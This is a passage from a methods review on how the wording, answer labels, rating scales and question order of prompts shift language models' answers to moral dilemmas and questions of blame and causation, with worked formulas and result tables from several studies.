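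Huang then asked each pair twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first. The average of the two contrasts is the word term, because the effect of position reverses between the two orders and cancels out. Half the difference between them is the position term.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest bias. Its contrast was −0.908 with "yes" printed first and −0.484 with "no" first. The second figure is calculated from the first and the two terms the paper gives.

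word term = (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696

position term = (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

When "yes" was listed first, Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to fewer than 5% of questions, even though half asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. Listing "no" first raised this to about 26%. Option order therefore shifted its answers toward the last option, whereas people filling in written surveys tend to favour the first. Most of the bias toward "no" remained after the order was balanced.

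Huang calculated these figures using only complete sets of four matching replies, and only 43% of the planned sets were complete. When "no" came first and the verb was "oppose", Huang's program could read an answer in 56% of Sonnet 4.5's replies, compared with 98.5% when "yes" came first. Most of the missing answers come from one printed order, so the position term is less reliable than the word term.

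### Could "no" to both be sincere?

Someone with no view about Billy might honestly answer "no" both when asked whether they approve and when asked whether they oppose. A contrast of −1 would then reflect neutrality rather than bias. Huang accepts that forced yes/no answers cannot fully rule this out, and assumes the two verbs are opposites.

He gives several reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. When models answered in their own words, they nearly always chose a course of action. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18. If being undecided produced the "no" answers, both models should have given many of them, but the word term was +0.01 for GPT-5.4 mini and −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5.

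The best test replaces the answer words with letters. A neutral model should still reject both statements, since the letters stand for the same two verdicts.

### Letters in place of yes and no

In this version the prompt ends with an instruction to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang varied whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and which option comes first, giving eight prompts per dilemma. Verdict attachment is the share of replies that mean "yes" minus the share that mean "no", across all eight prompts. The model's view of the dilemma cancels because "yes" supports the action in half the prompts and opposes it in the other half. A preference for a letter or a position cancels in the same way.

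Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.17). Its strong tendency to answer "no" disappeared when a letter stood for "no", which is evidence against the neutrality explanation. The +0.04 estimate is based on 11 dilemmas and fewer than half of the planned sets, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse pattern. Its ordinary yes/no contrast was −0.08, so it would look nearly unbiased on a standard test. When the options were labelled with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning that about 71% of its replies meant "yes", whether the prompt asked if it approved or if it opposed. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes acquiescence. Luna's attachment was almost the same with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so it did not come from the letters.

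| Model, reasoning off or at "none" | Contrast, "yes" first | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
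| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Luna's word term is smaller than expected, given that in a yes/no question it contains both the pull toward an answer word and the attachment to a verdict. If the two simply add up, a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" must have hidden the attachment. Huang's other label sets show no such pull. When he used the Chinese words for yes and no and swapped what they stood for, Luna's pull toward either word was close to zero (+0.02), and with "I do" and "I do not" it was +0.29, toward "I do". Alternatively, Luna's attachment may arise mainly in prompts that first define what each label means. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

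### Recasting the whole question

Huang changed one verb to reverse a question, but Cheung and colleagues had replaced the whole question, so that "yes" recommended one course of action in the first version and the opposite course in the second. Huang repeated his experiment in that style on three configurations, all without reasoning.

Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. All three new intervals include zero. Its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29, a lean toward "no" that had not appeared with the verb change. The two Claude models answered "no" even more often than before. Haiku 4.5's contrast went from −0.74 to −0.94 and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.91 to −0.96.

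Chance is an unlikely explanation. Repeating identical prompts days or weeks later gave the same answer 97.5% of the time for Haiku, 98.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for Luna. Luna's individual replies are noisy, but its average stance over the dilemmas barely changed between the two collections. Its verdict attachment of +0.42 therefore describes how it answers questions that swap "approve" for "oppose", not a general habit of the model.

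### How the paper's claim changed

The first version of Huang's paper covered fewer models and found verdict attachment close to zero in every leading model it tested with letters. It concluded that the "no" answers came from the question's surface form, not from a tendency to reject things. The current version reports a verdict attachment of +0.42 as a main result.

Most of the change comes from models added since the first version, including Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Luna, which have the largest attachments in the table above. The models Huang had already tested are still near zero when their reasoning settings match the earlier ones. The finding about rejection also holds up fairly well, since the large attachments are all toward "yes", though a few configurations lean slightly toward "no", such as Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, at −0.09. The general statement that nothing attaches to the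 verdict itself in leading models no longer holds.

### Letters have pulls of their own

Replacing yes and no with letters avoids a bias toward either word but can introduce a bias toward one letter. Sonnet 4.5 chose "B" in about 70% of its replies to the lettered prompts, whatever "B" meant, and Opus 5 did so in about 66%. Haiku 4.5 had only a slight preference for "B" but strongly favoured the minus sign over the plus sign. Sonnet 4.5's preference for "I do not" over "I do" was stronger than its preference for "B", at −0.60, though that figure comes from only nine dilemmas.

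The direction of the position pull also depends on the labels. Sonnet 5 favoured the last option with A and B (−0.22). Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last option with yes and no, but the first with plus and minus signs (+0.13). A researcher therefore cannot measure a model's position pull with one set of labels and subtract it from results obtained with another.

This helps explain the Moral Machine result. Changing "Case 1" to "(A)" replaces one set of biases with another, and either version can shift the apparent preference unless the researcher balances both labels and positions. In the first version of Huang's study, the bias was below 0.1 in every model he tested when the model chose directly between two described courses of action instead of answering yes or no.

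### Measuring the stance without a yes or no

Huang asked for ratings to test whether the models had a steady view beneath these effects. In one prompt, the model rates how morally acceptable the action is, from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable"). He varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the question word ("acceptable", "right" or "should"), which end of the scale meant approval, and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. These variations gave 24 forms of the prompt. The stance is the average difference between the ratings of the action and the alternative, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

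After Huang removed chance variation, each model's stance on a dilemma varied between forms with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21. Its stances on different dilemmas spanned 1.35 to 1.98 points of a two-point range. Nearly any form therefore distinguishes strongly opposed cases from strongly supported ones, but a spread of 0.2 is enough to change the sign of a stance near zero. Most of the variation came from the form, and only about a tenth came from rerunning the same prompt. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" had the largest effect, and the length of the scale had almost none.

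A small spread alone does not prove that a model has a view. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model from Nvidia that Huang tested separately, gave similar ratings across forms when it answered without reasoning, largely because it rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint.

Differences in ratings can also reflect real disagreement between models. Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial act in one dilemma, set in Rwanda, at +0.99, while the leading models averaged about −0.67. Huang checked whether Gemini had misread the scale. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it also chose the sacrificial act when answering in its own words.

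### When the wording matters: near a tie

The size of the yes/no effect varies from story to story, and Huang fitted a simple formula to describe how:

p± = sigmoid((stance ± m) / s), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The stance comes from the ratings. m measures how far the wording shifts the model along its own scale, and is negative for a shift toward "no". s measures how abruptly the model's verdicts change from "against" to "for" as the stance crosses zero. Huang fitted m and s separately for the word effect and the position effect.

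For the word effect, Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning has m = −0.111 and s = 0.199. It has a stance of +0.04 on a dilemma about a rope ladder, which is close to a tie. Putting these into the formula gives

p+ = sigmoid((0.04 − 0.111) / 0.199) = sigmoid(−0.36) = 0.41

p− = sigmoid((0.04 + 0.111) / 0.199) = sigmoid(0.76) = 0.68

The formula predicts that 41% of replies will support the act when the question asks about approval, and 68% when it asks about opposition. A researcher who used only one of these questions would report a majority against the act with the first, or a majority for it with the second.

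On the Robin Hood dilemma, the same model's stance is −0.84, and the formula gives 0.8% and 2.5% for the two wordings. The shift m is the same as before, but the model is so far from a tie that almost every reply goes against the act in either wording. A set of easy stories can therefore make a model look robust to wording when it is not.

The number s is easy to confuse with temperature because both are divisors in similar formulas. Temperature acts on the probabilities of the next word, while s describes how those probabilities depend on the model's rating of the dilemma. Huang measured both in two open models. Sampling matched a temperature of about 1, while s was between 0.27 and 0.30 and fell by roughly half when the models reasoned first.

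Huang tested the formula by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas before looking at any of them. On average, the predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49, while the predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one −0.32. The formula is a good account of why close cases flip, but it predicted the answers to single dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. A simpler method, which assumed that the averages from the old dilemmas would carry over unchanged, did worse on the word term and better on the position term.

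### What reasoning changes

Huang ran eight of the models at more than one reasoning setting. The setting does not fix how much a model reasons, so the table also shows the median number of reasoning tokens each model used across all its replies.

| Model | Requested reasoning | Median tokens used | Contrast, "yes" first | Verdict attachment, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 0 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
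| | Up to 8,000 tokens | 476 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0 | −0.74 | +0.04 |
| | Up to 8,000 tokens | 639 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| | Maximum | 191 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0 | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| | Up to 8,000 tokens | 7 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| | Maximum | 656 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 0 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| | Low | 65 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
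| | High | 229 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 0 | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| | Low | 0 | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| | High | 65 | −0.09 | +0.23 |

Reasoning reduced the lean toward "no" in the Claude models, most in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. GPT-5.4 mini had no yes/no bias when it answered immediately, but leaned toward "yes" when it reasoned. Luna's verdict attachment shrank at higher reasoning settings but stayed well above zero.

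Reasoning seems to have made Haiku 4.5 more decisive, so fewer dilemmas were close enough to a tie for the wording to matter. On a perfectly balanced dilemma, it would probably have been no less sensitive to wording. With reasoning, m for the word effect fell by 59%, but s fell by about as much. Only the ratio m/s matters at an exact tie, and it went from −1.11 to −1.21. In the formula, this gives a word contrast of −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. These estimates come from fits with wide margins, and the fit with reasoning carries a warning that many of Haiku's answers were all one way.

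The rule for reading replies is also part of the elicitation form, and it affects the reasoning comparison. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 put about a third of its yes/no answers in bold with a full stop inside the markers, and Huang's strict rule rejected them. Accepting these answers changes the model's contrast from −0.18 to −0.13.

Results can also depend on when a model is tested. Huang compared replies from Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same model name and without reasoning. One measure of its order effect roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the yes/no contrast stayed at −0.27. Himmelreich had also seen GPT-4o drift, but Huang's comparison shows that one kind of bias can drift while another stays the same, so a single overall score could miss the change.

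### Letting the model answer in its own words

Because each set of labels may bias answers in its own way, Huang also tested prompts without yes/no or lettered options. Twelve versions of the request told models that they must decide and asked them to state in their own words the one course of action they would take. Two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, then converted the written replies into verdicts.

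The two judges scored 23,035 replies from 21 configurations and agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both could score. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of all replies, and they never named opposite choices, so every disagreement was about whether the reply had made a choice at all. Swapping the order of the two options shown to the judge changed none of 2,257 verdicts, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123. The judges therefore did not show the position and label biases that affected models answering the dilemmas, probably because reading a stated choice is much easier than making one.

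Two language models could agree because they make the same mistakes, so Huang judged 120 of the harder replies himself without seeing the models' verdicts. When he and a model both found a choice in a reply, they almost always found the same one. They agreed less often on whether the reply made a choice, 88% of the time for one model and 78% for the other. The method is reliable for identifying which option a reply chose, but less reliable for hedged replies.

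The written choices also matched the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas within a configuration. Written answers can still depend on the wording of the request, and asking what the model would do is not quite the same as asking what it approves of. But they remove the printed options, with one extra model call per reply.

### From approval to causation

Huang tested approval of actions, Cheung and colleagues asked what people should do, and the Moral Machine is about whom to spare. Applying any of these results to a causation question such as "Did Billy cause the horse to break?" is an inference, because I found no study with a crossed design that directly tests such a question.

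A bias toward the last option or the word "no" could plausibly carry over from approval questions to causation questions, because it depends on the answer's position or wording, and causation questions can offer the same answers. If the formula holds there too, the effect should be largest on stories where the model is close to a tie. MoCa asked about each causal story in only one yes/no form, so such a bias would directly affect its agreement scores. But the approval results don't establish the direction of the bias on causation questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors on the clear causal stories leaned toward "yes".

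Verdict attachment would be harder to measure for causation than for approval, because "cause", unlike "approve", has no natural opposite. A researcher can still swap the order of the options and exchange what the letters mean, which would reveal any preference for a position or label. But without a reversed question, a model that names Billy as a cause in every form may believe that he was one, or may affirm whatever the question proposes. Asking whether Billy did *not* cause the break would reverse the question, but people and models can both be confused by a "yes" to a negative. A cleaner version might ask the model to choose between two full statements, one that Billy caused the break and the other that something else broke the horse. Even then, the two are not exact opposites, because the second also claims that there was another cause.

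## Rating scales and their anchor labels

Causing comes in degrees, so instead of asking whether Billy caused the horse to break, a researcher can ask to what extent he did, on a scale from "not at all" to "totally". The model then answers with a number, which removes any bias toward the words "yes" and "no". But the researcher now has to choose the number of points, whether to include a midpoint, which end comes first, and the anchor labels, which are the words attached to points on the scale.

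### What a point on the scale stands for

The anchor labels determine what a rating measures. The kidney study's responsibility question ran from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", which measures certainty, while a scale from "no blame" to "a lot of blame" measures an amount. Someone who is sure that Billy deserves a little blame should answer at the top of the first scale and near the bottom of the second.

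The midpoint is harder to interpret because a 4 on a 7-point blame scale could mean either moderate blame or that the rater cannot decide. Labeling every point removes some of this ambiguity, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) does so on a 7-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". Labels can also show that the midpoint isn't neutral. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), where the midpoint, 2, means "somewhat wrong", so a researcher who treats a 2 as undecided would miss a mild condemnation.

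Some scales also go below zero. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), people rated actions on a slider from −10 ("very morally wrong") to +10 ("very morally virtuous"). Negative numbers suit that question because virtue is the opposite of wrongness. The lowest amount of blame or causation is none, so it is unclear what a negative rating of either would mean.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026, *Change the Number, Change the Answer*) tested how much the choice of scale matters for current models, though not on blame or causation. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The 16 scales varied in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed only whole numbers or any number in the range, and in whether they were centred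 on zero or had no negative numbers.

To compare scores, they put each one on a range from 0 to 1:

z = (score − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They then compared pairs of scales that differed in one respect, measuring the average change in z and the share of texts that moved between three equal bands (low, middle and high).

| What changed | Average change in z | Texts that changed band |
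|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of this change. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to a 3-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, and the observed change was 0.146. Rounding to a 21-point scale would move them by only about 0.01, but the observed change was 0.078. The observed changes also include chance variation, because Jo and colleagues did not subtract a noise floor.

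Toxicity was the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of comments changing band, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the reviews. It is also the most similar to blame, because it is the only one of the three that runs from absence to strong presence instead of between two opposites. Negative numbers affected it most. The models seemed to take 0 to mean "not toxic" even when the scale ran from −5 to +5, so harmless comments landed in the middle of the range. If a model did the same with blame, a rating of 2 for Billy, meaning slight blame, would give z = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and z = 0.7 on a scale from −5 to +5.

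People also read negative numbers this way. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment that paired the same verbal endpoints with either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. Respondents chose the lower half less often when it was negative, because they took the bottom of the scale to mean the opposite of the quality rather than its absence. Toxicity was the only quality starting from none in the comparison of models, so it could be more sensitive for some other reason. Jo and colleagues still recommend scales without negative numbers for anything that starts from none. Detailed scoring criteria did not make the models' scores steadier.

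### Yes or no against a number

Replacing a rating with a yes/no question is a larger change. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the two formats on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o at temperature 0. The models played survey respondents with given profiles and judged 210 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal. They either rated their support from 0 to 10 or chose between supporting and opposing. Lu and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint as support and assigned ratings exactly on it at random.

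| Answer format | Share of answers in support |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| "Yes" for support, "No" for oppose | 60.7% |
| "1" for support, "0" for oppose | 65.7% |
| "0" for support, "1" for oppose | 58.7% |

The two-way format raised the share of negative verdicts by 9 to 16 percentage points. A tendency to choose the last option could explain part of the gap, since two of the three versions listed "oppose" last. But support also fell in the version that listed "oppose" first and used "1" for support. That drop was the smallest of the three and varied widely across models.

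The gap could arise because two-way answers are too negative or because ratings are too generous, with a model giving 6 out of 10 to a statement it would vote against. Lu and colleagues tested this with 213 news headlines whose sentiment people had already rated. The models called 39.9% of the headlines positive on a 6-point scale, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between the letters K and L, with the letters' meanings balanced. Compared with the human ratings, the models' ratings had no consistent lean, while their two-way answers leaned negative. The evidence for the negative lean is thin, because its 95% interval only just excludes zero (−1.74 to −0.02 in log-odds). The prompt also always explained the letter for "positive" first, so the order may have contributed to the lean.

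People can lean the other way. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in a yes/no format than on a continuous scale. None of these studies tested whether the same holds for blame. If it does, switching from a rating to "Is Billy to blame?" would make people harsher on him and models more lenient.

### Turning the scale round

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tested a 1-to-6 scale in both directions, using a questionnaire on general moral attitudes. It has 30 questions, six on each of five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), plus two control questions to catch inattentive respondents. Six open models answered in Norwegian, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians.

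The researchers read the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6, rescaled them to add up to one, and took the weighted average Σ k · p_k as the answer. In the reversed version, 1 meant the most and 6 the least, so they converted each digit d back to the forward scale as 7 − d. They also planned to compare asking questions one at a time with asking all 32 in a single prompt. With the single prompt, Gemma 4 gave readable answers to 27 of the 32 questions on the forward scale and 19 on the reversed one, while the three Qwen models gave none on either scale, so the researchers dropped the single-prompt half of the design.

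The human comparison used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

x contains the model's five totals, μ contains the Norwegian averages, and Σ describes how much people's totals vary and how they vary together. A lower d² means a more typical profile. A difference counts for less if Norwegians often differ from one another in the same way.

| Model | Forward | Reversed | Both directions averaged |
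|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | failed control questions | none |

Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance from the Norwegians for both models that could answer in either direction. Andersen and Dichas average the two directions because they can't tell which is closer to the model's actual profile. They claim only that the average doesn't depend on which direction a researcher chose, not that it is nearer the truth. Averaging removes the effect of direction only if that effect is equally strong both ways. Judging by the figures, they averaged the profiles before measuring the distance. If so, Gemma's forward and reversed profiles were about 1.8 apart on the same measure, half the averaged profile's distance from the Norwegians.

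Qwen3-8B passed the control questions with a probability of 99% on the forward scale and about 30% on the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas take this as a sign that the model responds to the digits rather than their labels.

Other studies also use both scale directions. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measures agreement with utilitarian statements and averages the scores from a normal and an inverted scale. The human version printed only 1, 4 and 7, so the prompt lists every number from 1 to 7. *Sparks of Rationality* also used both orders, for statements about wrongness and punishment, but kept the scores for each order separate.

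Averages can also make a model look human when it isn't responding to the questions. Three of the six models in the Norwegian study failed the control questions in both directions, yet their totals were close to the human totals. A model that spread its probability evenly over the six digits would average 3.5 per question, or 21 per concern. The Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity are 21.6, 22.0 and 20.0.

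### Full blame and full praise for the chairman

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose decision harms the environment as a side effect in one version of the story and helps it in the other. Of those who read the harmful version, 82% said the chairman brought about the side effect intentionally, compared with 23% for the helpful version. A large replication project later used a 7-point scale that ran from "no blame" or "no praise" to "a lot".

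Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave the 7-point version to GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) 520 times for each story at temperature 1. The model gave the harmful chairman the highest blame in every run and the helpful chairman the highest praise in 99.2% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it still gave the harmful chairman the highest blame in about 94% of runs, but it gave the helpful chairman no praise in 96.3%. For praise, then, the model almost always chose the last option in either order.

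The averages below are calculated from the shares Park and colleagues published. Their human shares for praise add up to 51%, probably because they divided by the combined number of participants in both versions, so the human praise average is rescaled and approximate.

| | People | GPT-3.5, "a lot" printed last | GPT-3.5, "a lot" printed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for harm | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
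| Praise for help | 2.5 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 3.5 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

The model shows no difference between blame and praise with one order, and a larger difference than people show with the other. Averaging the two orders, as in the Norwegian study, puts praise at 4.1, which is close to the midpoint, but almost no run gave that rating.

Rerunning the prompt would not have exposed the problem, because the answers barely varied between runs within each order. Uniform answers can also make a model seem to agree with people more than it does. The most common human blame rating was 7, chosen by 49% of people, so a model that answers 7 on every run matches the most common rating exactly. It would match just as well if it answered 7 to every story, and it misses the roughly half of people who chose a lower rating.

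The same uniformity can hide agreement between models and people. Standard measures of effect size divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers, so when a model's answers barely vary, the effect can be enormous or impossible to calculate. Park and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis of six of 14 studies because the model's answers were nearly identical. In another of the studies, about the generosity of gifts, the model preferred the same gift as people did, but its standardised effect was 9.25, compared with 0.78 for people.

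*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a platform that reruns published experiments with models as participants, keeps Knobe's original formats. The model answers yes or no on whether the chairman acted intentionally, and rates blame or praise from 0 to 6. This avoids converting between formats, and 0 is a natural number for "no blame". However, a 4 on this scale is a higher rating than a 4 on the replication's scale (z = 0.67 versus 0.50).

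The platform's agreement score for this study depends on whether models, like people, answer "intentional" more often for harm than for help. Four models averaged 0.968 out of 1. The score doesn't depend on blame or praise ratings, so a model could get the same score while giving every chairman a 6 on those.

### From a mean of 4.2 to a "yes"

Suppose ten people rate the blame in each of three stories, from 1 ("no blame") to 7 ("a lot of blame"), and the mean is 4.2 every time. In story A, eight people choose 4 and two choose 5. In story B, five choose 7, one chooses 3 and four choose 1. In story C, eight choose 5 and two choose 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

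To compare the ratings with a model's yes/no answers, a researcher has to decide which ratings count as "yes". The table applies four rules and then MoCa's three-way cut-offs. The last column shows how often a model that answers "yes" to all three stories would agree with people.

| Rule | Story A | Story B | Story C | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more is "yes" | 100%, yes | 50%, ambiguous | 80%, yes | 2 of 3 |
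| 5 or more is "yes" | 20%, no | 50%, ambiguous | 80%, yes | 1 of 3 |
| 6 or more is "yes" | 0%, no | 50%, ambiguous | 0%, no | 0 of 3 |
| Rescale the mean, (4.2 − 1) / 6 | 53%, ambiguous | 53%, ambiguous | 53%, ambiguous | 0 of 3 |

The model's answers and the human ratings do not change from row to row. Only the rule changes, and the agreement score falls from two thirds to zero.

Assuming that ratings follow a bell curve doesn't settle the matter. If μ is the mean, σ the spread and c the point at which people start to say "yes", then

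P(yes) = Φ((μ − c) / σ)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that value. With μ = 4.2, c = 4 and σ = 1.5, the formula gives 55%, which MoCa would class as ambiguous. Reducing σ to 0.5 gives 66%, a "yes", while keeping σ at 1.5 and moving c to 5 gives 30%, a "no". The mean alone fixes neither σ nor c.

A model's probability-weighted average rating of 4.2 can come from putting nearly all its probability on 4 or from dividing it between 1 and 7. The spread can be estimated from the digit probabilities or from repeated runs, but the cutoff c cannot, and the midpoint is a poor guess. Lu and colleagues used the midpoint, which overstated how often their models would say that they supported a statement.

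The reliable way to find c is to ask the same model both questions about the same stories and fit the curve, as Huang did for each model using questions about approval of actions.

### Blame and causation ratings themselves

Few studies test blame ratings directly. The clearest test is Park and colleagues' reversal of the blame and praise scales, but it used a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The next closest is Huang's test of acceptability ratings, which had a fairly small spread of 0.10 to 0.21 between forms. But acceptability has an opposite, and Jo and colleagues' toxicity result suggests that blame ratings could be less steady.

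None of these experiments changed only the anchor labels on a blame question, and none varied the scale for causation. The evidence from people on negative numbers comes from general surveys. These studies therefore don't show how anchor labels would affect ratings of the broken horse. Someone who thinks both children's weight was needed to break it might say Billy caused the break "a lot" but not "totally", so a scale ending in "totally" could give lower ratings than one ending in "a lot", even if the rater's view of Billy is the same.

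## Question order, placement of instructions and explaining before judging

After choosing a story, a question and a scale, a researcher still has to decide how to arrange the conversation. She can ask, in the same conversation or in separate ones, whether Billy caused the horse to break and whether he is to blame. She can put her instructions next to the story or in a separate message, and ask for a reason before or after the verdict. The evidence on these choices concerns moral verdicts and general opinions, not causation ratings.

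### Asking about causation before blame

In a fresh conversation, the model is given only the story and one question. When the researcher asks about causation and then about blame in the same conversation, the input for the blame question also includes the model's causation answer. That answer may be a "yes" that the software happened to draw, and it adds no fact about Billy or the horse.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, works through several ways in which one answer could affect the next. In a simple one, the model repeats its previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as it would in a fresh conversation. Let c be the chance of a "yes" to the causation question in a fresh conversation, and b the same chance for the blame question. If the blame question comes second, the chance of a "yes" to it is

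r · c + (1 − r) · b = b + r(c − b)

Suppose that c = 0.80, b = 0.40 and r = 0.25 (all invented).

| Question | "Yes" when it comes first | "Yes" when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Did Billy cause the break? | 80% | 70% |
| Is Billy to blame? | 40% | 50% |

Always asking about causation first would make the model's answers about blame split evenly instead of showing humanlike caution, and asking about blame first would weaken its causation verdict.

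Asking a model questions in sequence can be reasonable. Volunteers often answer several questions about one story, so a model that answers them in the same order may be the fairer comparison. Someone who has just denied that Billy caused the damage also has a good reason not to blame him. But the order is then part of the method, and the result is a rating of blame given after a causation question.

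### Order effects in people

People's moral verdicts also depend on what they have just judged. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of hypothetical cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some pairs were about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. The order effects were similar in size across all three groups. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that the philosophers, including those with doctorates in ethics, tended to show slightly larger order effects overall.

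In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley-type cases, in random order, from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). One was always the switch case, which is equivalent to the lever version. In the other, someone stops the runaway boxcar either by pushing a hiker into its path, as in the footbridge version, or by dropping a person through a trapdoor.

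The switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. The push's rating changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had already condemned the push seem to have adjusted their view of the switch to match. When the push came first, 45% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 24% when the switch came first.

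Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others and gave the two cases the same rating less often (39% against 54%), but their order effects were no smaller. Order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or a stable opinion about it.

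### How a model's answer affects its next one

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open models of very different sizes. The test used 120 subjects, such as chess, with six yes/no questions about each ("Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?"). Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply to one question, asked another question about the same subject, and computed

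κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No")

Here ℓ is the log-odds of a "yes" to the later question, the logarithm of P("Yes") / P("No"). A positive κ means that an earlier "yes" makes another "yes" more likely. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause any difference in ℓ.

Changing that one word moved the chance of a later "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

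The direction of the effect varied. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, κ was positive for only 19% of question pairs, whereas it would be positive for nearly all of them if models simply repeated themselves. Some negative values are sensible, because a model that has just called chess a sport should be less ready to call it mainly a hobby. But consistency can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which changed with the system prompt even though the questions and inserted answers were the same. An earlier "yes" made a later one more likely in 12% of pairs when the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey, and in 81% when it described the model as a helpful assistant.

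Armstrong also found that, within each model, most of the effect comes from one component of its internal activity, which is the same for every topic. Removing that component left at most 17% of the effect.

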